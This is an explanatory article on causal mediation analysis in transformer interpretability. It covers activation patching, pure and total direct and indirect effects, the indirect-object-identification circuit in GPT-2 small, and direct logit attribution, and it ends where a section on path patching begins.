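# Direct and indirect effects of transformer components

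## Transformers as causal graphs

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, predicts the next word of a text using many small computing units. When a researcher alters one of these units and the prediction changes, the unit's direct effect is any part of the change that went straight from the unit to the output. Its indirect effect is any part that went through later units, which take the altered result as input and produce different results themselves. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its outcome. They are now common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, describes much of that field in these terms, with the network's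 intermediate computations as the mediators between input and output.

The distinction matters because a unit with a large effect may only be passing on an answer that earlier units computed.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. From then on, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, because at any depth it is just the sum of the original embedding and what the layers so far have added. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. That result stays available to all later layers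 unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has two halves, a set of attention heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $x$ is the stream at the start of a layer, $h_j$ its heads and $m$ its MLP, the layer does this:

$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, so none of them can receive another's output as input, but the layer's MLP runs after them and can receive the outputs of them all.

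Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and nothing else in a transformer does. A head's operation splits into two separable questions, where to look and what to copy. For the first, the head computes a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at every position it might read from. The dot products of query and keys go through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The resulting weight $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. For the second, the head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

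$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a position can only attend to itself and earlier positions. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies from them. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing the information at the positions it attends to or by changing which positions those are.

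The MLP works on each position separately. It contains a layer of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes that sum through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream. So a neuron contributes one term to the running sum, just as a head does, and it makes sense to treat either as one component.

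After the last layer, the model applies a layer norm, which centres the residual stream vector and rescales it to a standard size, and then the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream, and a softmax over all the logits gives the model's probabilities for the next token. Apart from the rescaling, each logit is a sum that includes a term for every head and every neuron at the last position. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so the terms are not quite separate, and anyone measuring a direct effect has to decide how to handle it.

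The residual stream is also why direct and indirect effects need to be separated. In a network where each layer read only the previous layer's output, an early layer could affect the network's output only through the later layers. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries an early layer's output past the later components, so that layer can affect the network's output both directly and through them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about information from the input, which can bypass any component a researcher singles out.

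### A forward pass as a causal graph

A forward pass, which is one run of a model on one prompt, is easy to draw as a graph with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component reads what another has written. Since all components write into the same stream, arrows run from each component to every component in later layers, from each head to the MLP of its own layer, and from everything to the output. The graph has no loops. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) started from this graph in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models. In it, the input is an ancestor of every node, the output is a descendant of every node, and a neuron or head in between is a possible mediator.

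Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. This choice affects which effects can count as indirect, because an effect can be indirect only if the component it passes through is a node.

A forward pass is a causal graph in a stronger sense than most diagrams called causal graphs. The model's code specifies the arrows, so researchers don't have to infer them from data. The computation is also deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same activations (the numbers that the components output). For this reason, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a general theory of causal explanation for neural networks, leaves probability out of its framework. Researchers can also overwrite any node's value with any other and run the rest of the model from there.

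Vig and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which a drug gives some patients a headache, the patients take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find out how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, we would want to know how a given patient would have fared on the drug if they had taken the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. No trial can show this, or even how the same patient would have fared without the drug, because each patient is either treated or not. Statisticians therefore have to work from comparisons between groups and from assumptions about them.

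A language model can be run again on the same sentence with one word changed, so we can observe both outcomes. Given "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model that Vig and colleagues used as their running example assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. We can also observe the outcome of a third run that has no counterpart in the clinic, in which the prompt still contains "nurse" but one chosen neuron is set to the value it took for "man".

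This removes a problem of estimation but not the problem of interpretation. Researchers still average over many prompts, and their results hold only for the kind of prompt they averaged over. They can also set a node to values that no real text would produce, and how later layers respond to such values may reveal little about how the model normally works.

### Ablation and activation patching

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's information and checks what breaks. The variants differ in what they put in its place.

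Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant, in which case removing it does damage unrelated to the information the component supplied on this prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, uses averages from 20,000 samples, with a separate average for each token position. But an average of many activations is usually not an activation that any single prompt produces. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's value on another prompt, drawn at random.

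Activation patching replaces the random prompt with a carefully matched one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three forward passes. The first runs the model on a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour of interest, and stores the activations. The second runs it on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information that the behaviour needs. The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation overwritten by its stored clean value. If this restores the clean answer, the component held information that matters for the behaviour. This procedure is called denoising. In noising, the researcher instead puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the answer is lost.

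The corrupted prompt determines which components activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that process the landmark. If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds components that detect the language but may miss those that recall the city, since they do the same thing on both prompts.

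Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented two-step mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour, but denoising the head alone does not, because the word at the position of "Peace" is still wrong. The neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output, since it comes from a run in which everything before the neuron was clean. Restoring the answer by denoising a late component is therefore weak evidence that the answer originated there.

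All of this requires a number for "the answer". The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. Because of the softmax, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities, and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. A component that merely makes names more likely than other words leaves the difference between two names unchanged. For patching experiments Zhang and Nanda rescale it:

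$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean performance in full. Values outside this range can occur.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of what researchers know about direct and indirect effects in transformers comes from one task in one small model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes prompts such as

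> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S) and appears twice, at positions Wang and colleagues label S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction from the last token of the prompt, here "to", which they label END. They generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the mean logit difference between IO and S was 3.56, and the model ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of IO was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

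Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by keeping the template and putting in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the original names and the repetition that identifies the answer. They also computed their mean ablations over these prompts, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name is duplicated.

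A different corruption swaps the roles, so that "Mary" gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. A name is still duplicated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the effect of noising them under each corruption. Head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) came second with three unrelated names, but it and three other heads of its type fell out of the top 26 with the two names swapped.

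A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. A circuit is a subgraph of the model that is responsible for a behaviour. In the table, a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large attention weight.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
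|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, copy information about S from the token before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1, using what the previous token heads wrote there, and give the same kind of signal as the duplicate token heads |
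| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attend to S2 and alter the name movers' queries so that these attend less to S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to IO and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, attend to names as the name movers do, but push the logit of the attended name down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model and take over much of the copying when the name movers are ablated |

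The evidence for these labels varies in strength. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 still attended to the earlier copy of the current token, so their role does not depend on the IOI templates. Head 0.10 failed the same test, and Wang and colleagues call it "fuzzy". They also did not have time to check the weights, which would have shown how the duplicate token and induction heads work.

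The circuit contains no MLPs either. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The MLPs clearly do something that the circuit does not explain. Still, Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the circuit as the closest thing to a ground truth for a realistic language model, and it remains the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components.

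Ordinary activation patching does not recover this full set of heads. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time, with role-swapped prompts as the corruption, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the measure, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. Using probability instead, they missed one of the negative name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires close manual inspection and a way to patch single paths through the graph.

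## Two meanings of direct and indirect effect

Researchers who patch components use "direct effect" and "indirect effect" in two ways, depending on whether they treat the input or the component as the cause. For example, a head might copy a name from the prompt and write it straight to the output. If the input is the cause, the head's contribution is an indirect effect, because the input acts through the head. If the head is the cause, the same contribution is a direct effect, because no other component lies between the head and the output.

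Both uses rest on definitions that come from epidemiology and causal inference.

### Nested counterfactuals

In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland (1992) wanted to separate the direct effects of an exposure on a disease from effects "relayed through an intermediate variable". Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain the idea with a trial of a programme that gets smokers to quit. Suppose quitting makes both heart attacks and high blood pressure less likely. The direct effect of quitting is the part of the benefit that doesn't come through blood pressure. It is the difference between the outcome a smoker would have if he quit but his blood pressure developed as if he had kept smoking, and the outcome he would have if he simply kept smoking. The first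 outcome is a nested counterfactual, because it contains a second hypothetical, the blood pressure he would have had as a smoker.

The same idea applies to a language model. Let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one. $M(a)$ is the activation of component $M$ on input $a$, and $Y(a)$ is the model's output, expressed as a number such as the logit difference. $Y(a, m)$ is the output when the model runs on $a$ with $M$'s activation replaced by $m$. Replacing an activation with the value it already had changes nothing, so $Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a)$. The nested counterfactual is $Y(a, M(a'))$, the output on the clean input when $M$ takes the value it would have had on the corrupted input.

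Medicine has no equivalent of this patched run. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which the same people are observed both with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Judea Pearl later found conditions under which the data are enough to separate the two. But Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomised experiment could test one of his assumptions, because it relates what happens to a person under one treatment to what would have happened to them under another.

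A small network makes the definitions concrete. Its input is a single number $x$, and it has two components:

$$A = 2x, \qquad B = A \cdot x, \qquad Y = A + B + x.$$

As in a transformer, the output is a sum, and the later component $B$ reads both the original input and what $A$ wrote. On the clean input $x = 1$, both $A$ and $B$ equal 2, so $Y = 5$. On the corrupted input $x = 0$, everything is 0. The total effect of the input is the difference between the two runs:

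$$TE = Y(a) - Y(a') = 5 - 0 = 5.$$

Now treat $A$ as the mediator and mix the inputs. With $x = 1$ but $A$ overwritten by 0, $B$ is also 0 and the output is 1. With $x = 0$ but $A$ overwritten by 2, $B$ is still 0, because it multiplies $A$ by $x$, and the output is 2. Together with the two ordinary runs, this gives four outputs:

| | $A$ at its corrupted value (0) | $A$ at its clean value (2) |
|---|---|---|
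| Input corrupted ($x = 0$) | 0 | 2 |
| Input clean ($x = 1$) | 1 | 5 |

Moving down a column changes the input while $A$ stays the same, which gives a direct effect of the input. Moving along a row changes $A$ while the input stays the same, which gives an indirect effect. The direct effect differs between the two columns, and the indirect effect differs between the two rows, so the literature has several names for each.

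### Controlled and natural effects

A direct effect is what the cause does while the mediator stays unchanged, but "unchanged" can mean different things. For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter picks a value $m$ and holds the mediator there in both runs:

$$CDE(m) = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m).$$

In the small network, the controlled direct effect is $m + 1$, so it is 1 when the experimenter holds $A$ at 0, 3 when $A$ is 2, and 11 when $A$ is 10. The effect depends on $m$, and some values of $m$ may never occur in practice. The natural direct effect does not require choosing $m$, because the mediator takes the value it would have under the corrupted input. It is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, which equals 1 in the example.

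The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only for the headaches a certain drug gives him, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on him is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and holding his aspirin at zero stops the drug from working. But the controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives him aspirin with or without the drug. A researcher should use the controlled effect to predict what the drug would do if doctors prescribed everyone the same dose of aspirin, and the natural effect to predict what it would do if its manufacturer eliminated the headaches and patients otherwise kept to their usual habits.

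*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the natural direct effect as the effect with the arrow from the cause to the mediator switched off, and the controlled direct effect as the effect with the arrow from the mediator to the outcome switched off. For a single prompt in a deterministic model, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at $m = M(a')$. Their averages over many prompts differ because the natural effect uses each prompt's own mediator value, while the controlled effect uses the same value for every prompt.

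Richardson and Rotnitzky find another definition in Robins's early work. It applies only to people whose mediator would have the same value with or without the treatment, so it is undefined if the treatment changes everyone's mediator. This definition is of little use for transformers, because a head's output is a vector of real numbers and almost any relevant change to the prompt will alter it slightly.

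Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the path through it, but there is no variable we can hold fixed to block a direct arrow from cause to outcome while leaving the mediator free to vary. Pearl's solution was to keep the cause at its reference value and set the mediator to the value it would have taken had the cause changed. The indirect effect is then $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, which activation patching can measure.

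Ablation therefore does not always measure an indirect effect of the input. Zero ablation of $M$ on the clean prompt gives $Y(a) - Y(a, 0)$, which is the effect of overwriting $M$ with zero. This is an effect of the input through $M$ only if $M$ would be zero on some corrupted input. That is true of $A$ in the small network, but it is rarely true of an attention head. Mean ablation has the same problem, but resample ablation avoids it because the replacement value comes from a real prompt that can serve as $a'$.

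### Pure and total effects

The four outputs in the table above give two direct and two indirect effects. In the table below, $M$ is the component $A$.

| Effect of the input | Definition | Value for $A$ | Name in Pearl and in Vig and colleagues | Name in Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | 1 | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect |
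| Total direct effect (TDE) | $Y(a) - Y(a', M(a))$ | 3 | – | – |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | 2 | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | 4 | – | Natural indirect effect |

A pure effect starts from the fully corrupted run and changes one thing. A total effect starts from the fully clean run and takes one thing away. Robins and Greenland combined the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect, and these always add up to the total effect of the input (here $1 + 4 = 5$). So do the total direct and pure indirect effects ($3 + 2 = 5$). The two pure effects add up to only 3. The missing 2 is the interaction:

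$$INT = TIE - PIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when both the component and the rest of the model have their clean values. Here it comes from $B$, which multiplies the two together. For Pearl's aspirin patient, the interaction is the whole effect. The treatment makes him better, but both pure effects are zero because neither the drug nor the aspirin would help him alone.

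By Pearl's theorem, the total effect of going from $a'$ to $a$ equals the natural indirect effect of that change minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from $a$ to $a'$. The natural direct effect of the reverse change is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a)$, so subtracting it is the same as adding the total direct effect. The theorem is therefore the second of the sums above ($3 + 2 = 5$) in different notation. In a linear model, reversing the change only reverses the sign of each effect, so the pure and total versions are equal, and the natural direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total effect.

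The names are confusing because papers use "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total version. Pearl renamed Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect the "natural" direct effect, and his natural indirect effect is also the pure one. Vig and colleagues follow him. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele and call the total version the natural indirect effect, since noising is now the more common experiment and measures the total version. Denoising measures the pure version. The "natural indirect effect" through $A$ could therefore be 2 or 4, depending on the paper's convention.

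The two conventions are closely related. If the clean input is the reference and the change is to the corrupted one, Pearl's formula gives the total indirect effect with the sign reversed. A reader therefore has to check which input the rest of the model was running on when the researchers patched the component.

### The component as mediator and as source

In all of the definitions so far, the input is the cause and the component is a mediator. The indirect effect goes through the component, and the direct effect takes every other path to the output. If the mediator is one head in GPT-2 small, the direct effect includes everything that reaches the output through the other 143 heads and the 12 MLPs.

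Someone studying a head usually wants to know instead whether what it writes affects the model's output directly or only after later components read it. Here the head is the cause, and the later components are the mediators. To distinguish the two meanings, it helps to speak of an effect *through* or *around* a component when the input is the cause, and of the direct or indirect effect *of* a component when the component is the cause.

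The two readings meet in the noising experiment, where $M(a')$ replaces $M(a)$ in the clean run. Components before $M$, and heads beside it in the same layer, keep their clean values, while everything that depends on $M$ responds to the change. The loss in output is

$$Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = TIE.$$

The left-hand side is the total effect of $M$ as a source, because it compares two runs on the same input that differ only in the value the researcher assigns to $M$. The right-hand side is the total indirect effect of the input through $M$. The two sides are equal in any model because the equality follows from the definitions. For denoising, the same argument shows that the pure indirect effect through a component equals its total effect as a source in the corrupted run.

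This total effect splits again. Write $m$ for $M(a)$ and $m'$ for $M(a')$, and let $L(m)$ stand for the values that all later components take in the clean run when $M$ is set to $m$. Let $Y_a(m, l)$ be the output in the clean run when the final sum contains $m$ from the component and $l$ from the later components. Then

$$\text{total effect of } M = Y_a(m, L(m)) - Y_a(m', L(m')),$$

$$\text{direct effect of } M = Y_a(m, L(m)) - Y_a(m', L(m)),$$

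$$\text{indirect effect of } M = Y_a(m, L(m)) - Y_a(m, L(m')).$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the value of $M$ that the output receives and freezes the later components at their clean values. For the indirect effect, the output still receives the clean value of $M$, but the later components take the values they would have if $M$ were corrupted. Both are natural effects in Pearl's sense, with $M$ in place of the input and the later components as the mediator. Path patching is based on Pearl's extension of this construction to any chosen set of paths.

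Like the pure effects of the input, these direct and indirect effects are not guaranteed to add up to the total effect. In a transformer they come close, because each logit is a sum of separate terms apart from the final rescaling. If the scaling factor stays fixed and the measure is logit difference, they add up exactly, even if later components respond nonlinearly to $M$.

In the small network, $A$ is the source and $B$ is the only later component. The clean run has $x = 1$, $A = 2$ and $B = 2$. To measure $A$'s direct effect, we replace $A$ with 0 in the final sum but keep $B$ at 2. The output falls from 5 to $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$, so the direct effect is 2. To measure the indirect effect, we keep $A$ at 2 in the final sum but recompute $B$ with $A$ set to 0. This makes $B$ 0 and the output $2 + 0 + 1 = 3$, so the indirect effect through $B$ is also 2. These sum to 4, the total indirect effect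 of the input through $A$. The whole effect of the input, 5, consists of 1 that bypasses $A$, 2 that goes through $A$ and then straight to the output, and 2 that goes through $A$ and then $B$.

The split between direct and indirect effect depends on which run the researcher starts from. In the corrupted run, $A$'s direct effect is still 2, but its indirect effect is 0, because $B$ multiplies what $A$ writes by $x = 0$. A researcher who only denoised $A$ would conclude that it affects the model's output only directly.

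Whether an effect is direct also depends on which components are nodes. If only attention heads are nodes, an effect that passes from a head through a later MLP counts as direct.

The effects through different components also cannot be treated as shares of a total. In the small network, noising $B$ lowers the output by 2 and noising $A$ lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 6, although the total effect is 5, because both include the route through $A$ and then $B$. In a deep model, many routes run through dozens of components, so the single-component effects may add up to far more than the total effect.

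### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models. They cited one earlier application to black-box models, which had measured only total and controlled direct effects on simple data. Their own study treats the component as a mediator throughout. They used the unedited prompt as the reference $a'$ and edited it to change the gender it suggests.

In the nurse example, they measured the output as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which is about 0.14 with "nurse" in the prompt and 13.1 with "man". They defined every effect as a proportional change from the reference, because the ratio varies widely from prompt to prompt. The total effect here is

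$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6,$$

or about 93.8 without rounding the two ratios first. In other words, the edit makes "he" over ninety times more likely relative to "she".

Not all of this is bias, because "man" is male by definition and should make "he" more likely. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but behaved the same way after "man", would still have a total effect of about 12. So the method traces how the model handles gender information in general, including information it should use. Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, with each edit going against the stereotype, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights.

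Vig and colleagues used these prompts to study neurons, by which they mean single coordinates of the model's representation of the profession word at a given layer, not MLP neurons. They measured the pure indirect effect through a neuron by running the model on "nurse" with that coordinate set to its value for "man". In GPT-2 small, setting the best 4% of coordinates matched the effect of setting all of them, and 57% of that group came from the word embeddings and the first layer. Overwriting the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, which guarantees a large joint effect at that layer, so the early position of these coordinates is less informative than it might seem. The experiment's contribution is to show that a small fraction of the coordinates accounts for so much of the effect.

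The individual effects of the coordinates summed to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while their combined effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. That may be true, but their measure would produce some of this gap anyway. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1. Together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3, even though their contributions add on a logarithmic scale.

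To study attention, Vig and colleagues needed sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and took them from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the candidate continuations are "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the output is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The mediators are the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. They overwrote only these weights and not each head's whole output, so the experiment concerns which words each head attends to.

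The effects are far smaller on Winobias, where the edit raised the ratio in GPT-2 small by an average of 25%. Vig and colleagues calculated that average after removing the examples with a negative total effect, and then the quarter of the rest with the weakest effects. Across all 160 examples, the average was 11.5%. The results therefore describe how the model produces the bias in sentences where it shows one, and are weaker evidence of how common the bias is.

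A few heads accounted for most of the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues added heads to a set one at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of overwriting all 144, and the first six they picked were all in layers 4 and 5. The remaining 134 heads also had effects, but many of them reduced the indirect effect, and overwriting all the heads includes those reductions. Unlike the neurons, the heads acted largely independently of one another. The sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

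Vig and colleagues also overwrote all the heads at once in five versions of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and compared the indirect effect with the direct one. The indirect effect was larger in every version but the smallest, so most of the pronoun's influence went through the attention weights. The rest of its influence is direct only in the mediator sense. Even with the attention weights held fixed, changing "she" to "he" alters the pronoun's representation, and every MLP can process that change before it reaches the output. Vig and colleagues suggest, for instance, that "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of who was mentioned earlier in the sentence.

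Vig and colleagues were surprised that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, both for the strongest single heads and for all heads together. Nonlinear models do not guarantee this. They showed that it holds whenever the total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect, that is, when the interaction is zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later attributed the near-equality to how little the prompts differ. The pattern also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. For the neurons, by contrast, additivity holds trivially when all of them change at once, because overwriting every coordinate of the only word that differs leaves no effect that bypasses them.

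None of these experiments separates a head's direct effect from its indirect effect. The heads in layers 4 and 5 might have changed the output directly, or they might have supplied information that later heads and MLPs turned into a preference for one continuation.

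## A component's direct effect on the output

A component's direct effect is easier to measure than its indirect effect. Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can pick out one component's term and calculate what it adds to each logit. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, needs only one run of the model.

### Direct logit attribution

Let $r$ be the residual stream at the last token position, after the last layer. It is a sum of vectors $w_c$, one for each component $c$, with the embedding counted as a component too. GPT-2's final layer norm subtracts the mean of $r$'s coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. For a prompt from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two logits we care about are the dot products of the result with the names' unembedding vectors,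 $u_{IO}$ and $u_S$. The logit difference is

$$LD = \left\langle u_{IO} - u_S,\ \gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma} + \beta \right\rangle,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean, $\gamma$ the gain, $\beta$ the offset, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The only obstacle to splitting this into separate terms is $\sigma$, which depends on the whole of $r$. If we hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the run, we can move the gain and the centring to the other side of the dot product. Let $d$ be the vector $\gamma \odot (u_{IO} - u_S)$ with its own mean subtracted. Then

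$$LD = \sum_c \frac{\langle w_c, d \rangle}{\sigma} + k,$$

where $k$ comes from the offset and is the same for every prompt with the same two names. The term $\langle w_c, d \rangle / \sigma$ is the direct logit attribution of component $c$. It is zero if the component writes at right angles to $d$, however much it writes.

The same derivation works for any output computed linearly from the stream. For example, reward models score an answer with a single number, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies the derivation to them by replacing $d$ with the vector that produces the score. The contributions and a constant should then add up to the model's score, and the library's tests check this to floating-point precision.

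A head's term also splits further, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. In the notation of the earlier formula for a head, with $T$ as the last position, position $j$ contributes

$$\frac{A_{Tj}\,\langle W_O W_V x_j,\ d \rangle}{\sigma}.$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums such terms over whole spans of a prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token.

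In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) divides the logits into what a head writes and what later layers write, and calls these the direct and indirect effects. But later layers would write something even if the head wrote nothing, so only the part of their output that depends on the head is its indirect effect.

A direct effect compares two values of a component, $m$ and $m'$. With the scale fixed, it equals the attribution of $m$ minus the attribution of $m'$, so the attribution of $m$ alone is the direct effect of replacing $m$ with zero. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, its attribution includes that vector's full contribution, even though the vector carries no information about the prompt.

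### Freezing or recomputing the layer norm

A two-dimensional example shows what depends on $\sigma$. Suppose the final norm just divides the stream vector by its length. The unembedding vectors are $(3, 1)$ for "Mary" and $(-2, 1)$ for "John", so $d = (5, 0)$. The embedding, a head and an MLP write the vectors in the table. Their sum, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so the model's logit difference is $5 \cdot 3/5 = 3$.

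The third column gives each component's direct logit attribution. For the last column, we delete the component's vector from the final sum, leave the other two unchanged, and recompute the length.

| Component | Writes | Effect with length frozen | Effect with length recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | −0.54 |
| Head | $(4, 0)$ | 4 | 4.21 |
| MLP | $(0, 4)$ | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | $(3, 4)$ | 3 | 1.68 |

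The effects add up to the model's logit difference when the length is frozen, but not when it is recomputed. Recomputing the length also gives the MLP a sizeable effect, although it writes nothing in the direction of $d$. Deleting its vector shortens the stream from 5 to 3, so the norm enlarges what is left and the logit difference rises from 3 to 5. The MLP therefore makes the model less confident without favouring either name. GPT-2 may contain components that work like this. Earlier researchers proposed that layer norm helps language models regulate their confidence, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons" are inactive in versions of the model without layer norm.

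If $\sigma'$ is the scale after the deletion, the recomputed effect minus the frozen one is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right) \langle r - w_c,\ d \rangle.$$

The gap is small if the component barely changes the scale, or if the other components leave the two names nearly level.

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the recomputed effect by 49% of the effect's typical size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. This is a large error for a method that researchers often treat as exact. However, they measured the logit of the correct next token, and the error could be quite different for a task like IOI, which is measured by the difference between two logits. By the formula above, the error in a single logit is proportional to everything the other components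 contribute to that logit, and much of that contribution cancels when we subtract a second logit.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without layer norm, replacing each $\sigma$ in turn with a fixed average. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, this raised cross-entropy loss on filtered text by between 0.03 and 0.1, compared with the best version that kept layer norm. The error in the resulting GPT-2 small was 0%, because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant. Researchers can use these models when they need exact direct effects, though their findings may not apply to the original GPT-2.

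### The search for the name movers

Wang and colleagues began their study of the IOI task by testing which heads in GPT-2 small affect the logits directly. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the head's output at END with its output on a matching prompt that contained three unrelated names. They froze all the other heads at their original values and recomputed the MLPs and layer norms. This is the simplest use of path patching, which replaces a component's activation only along chosen paths.

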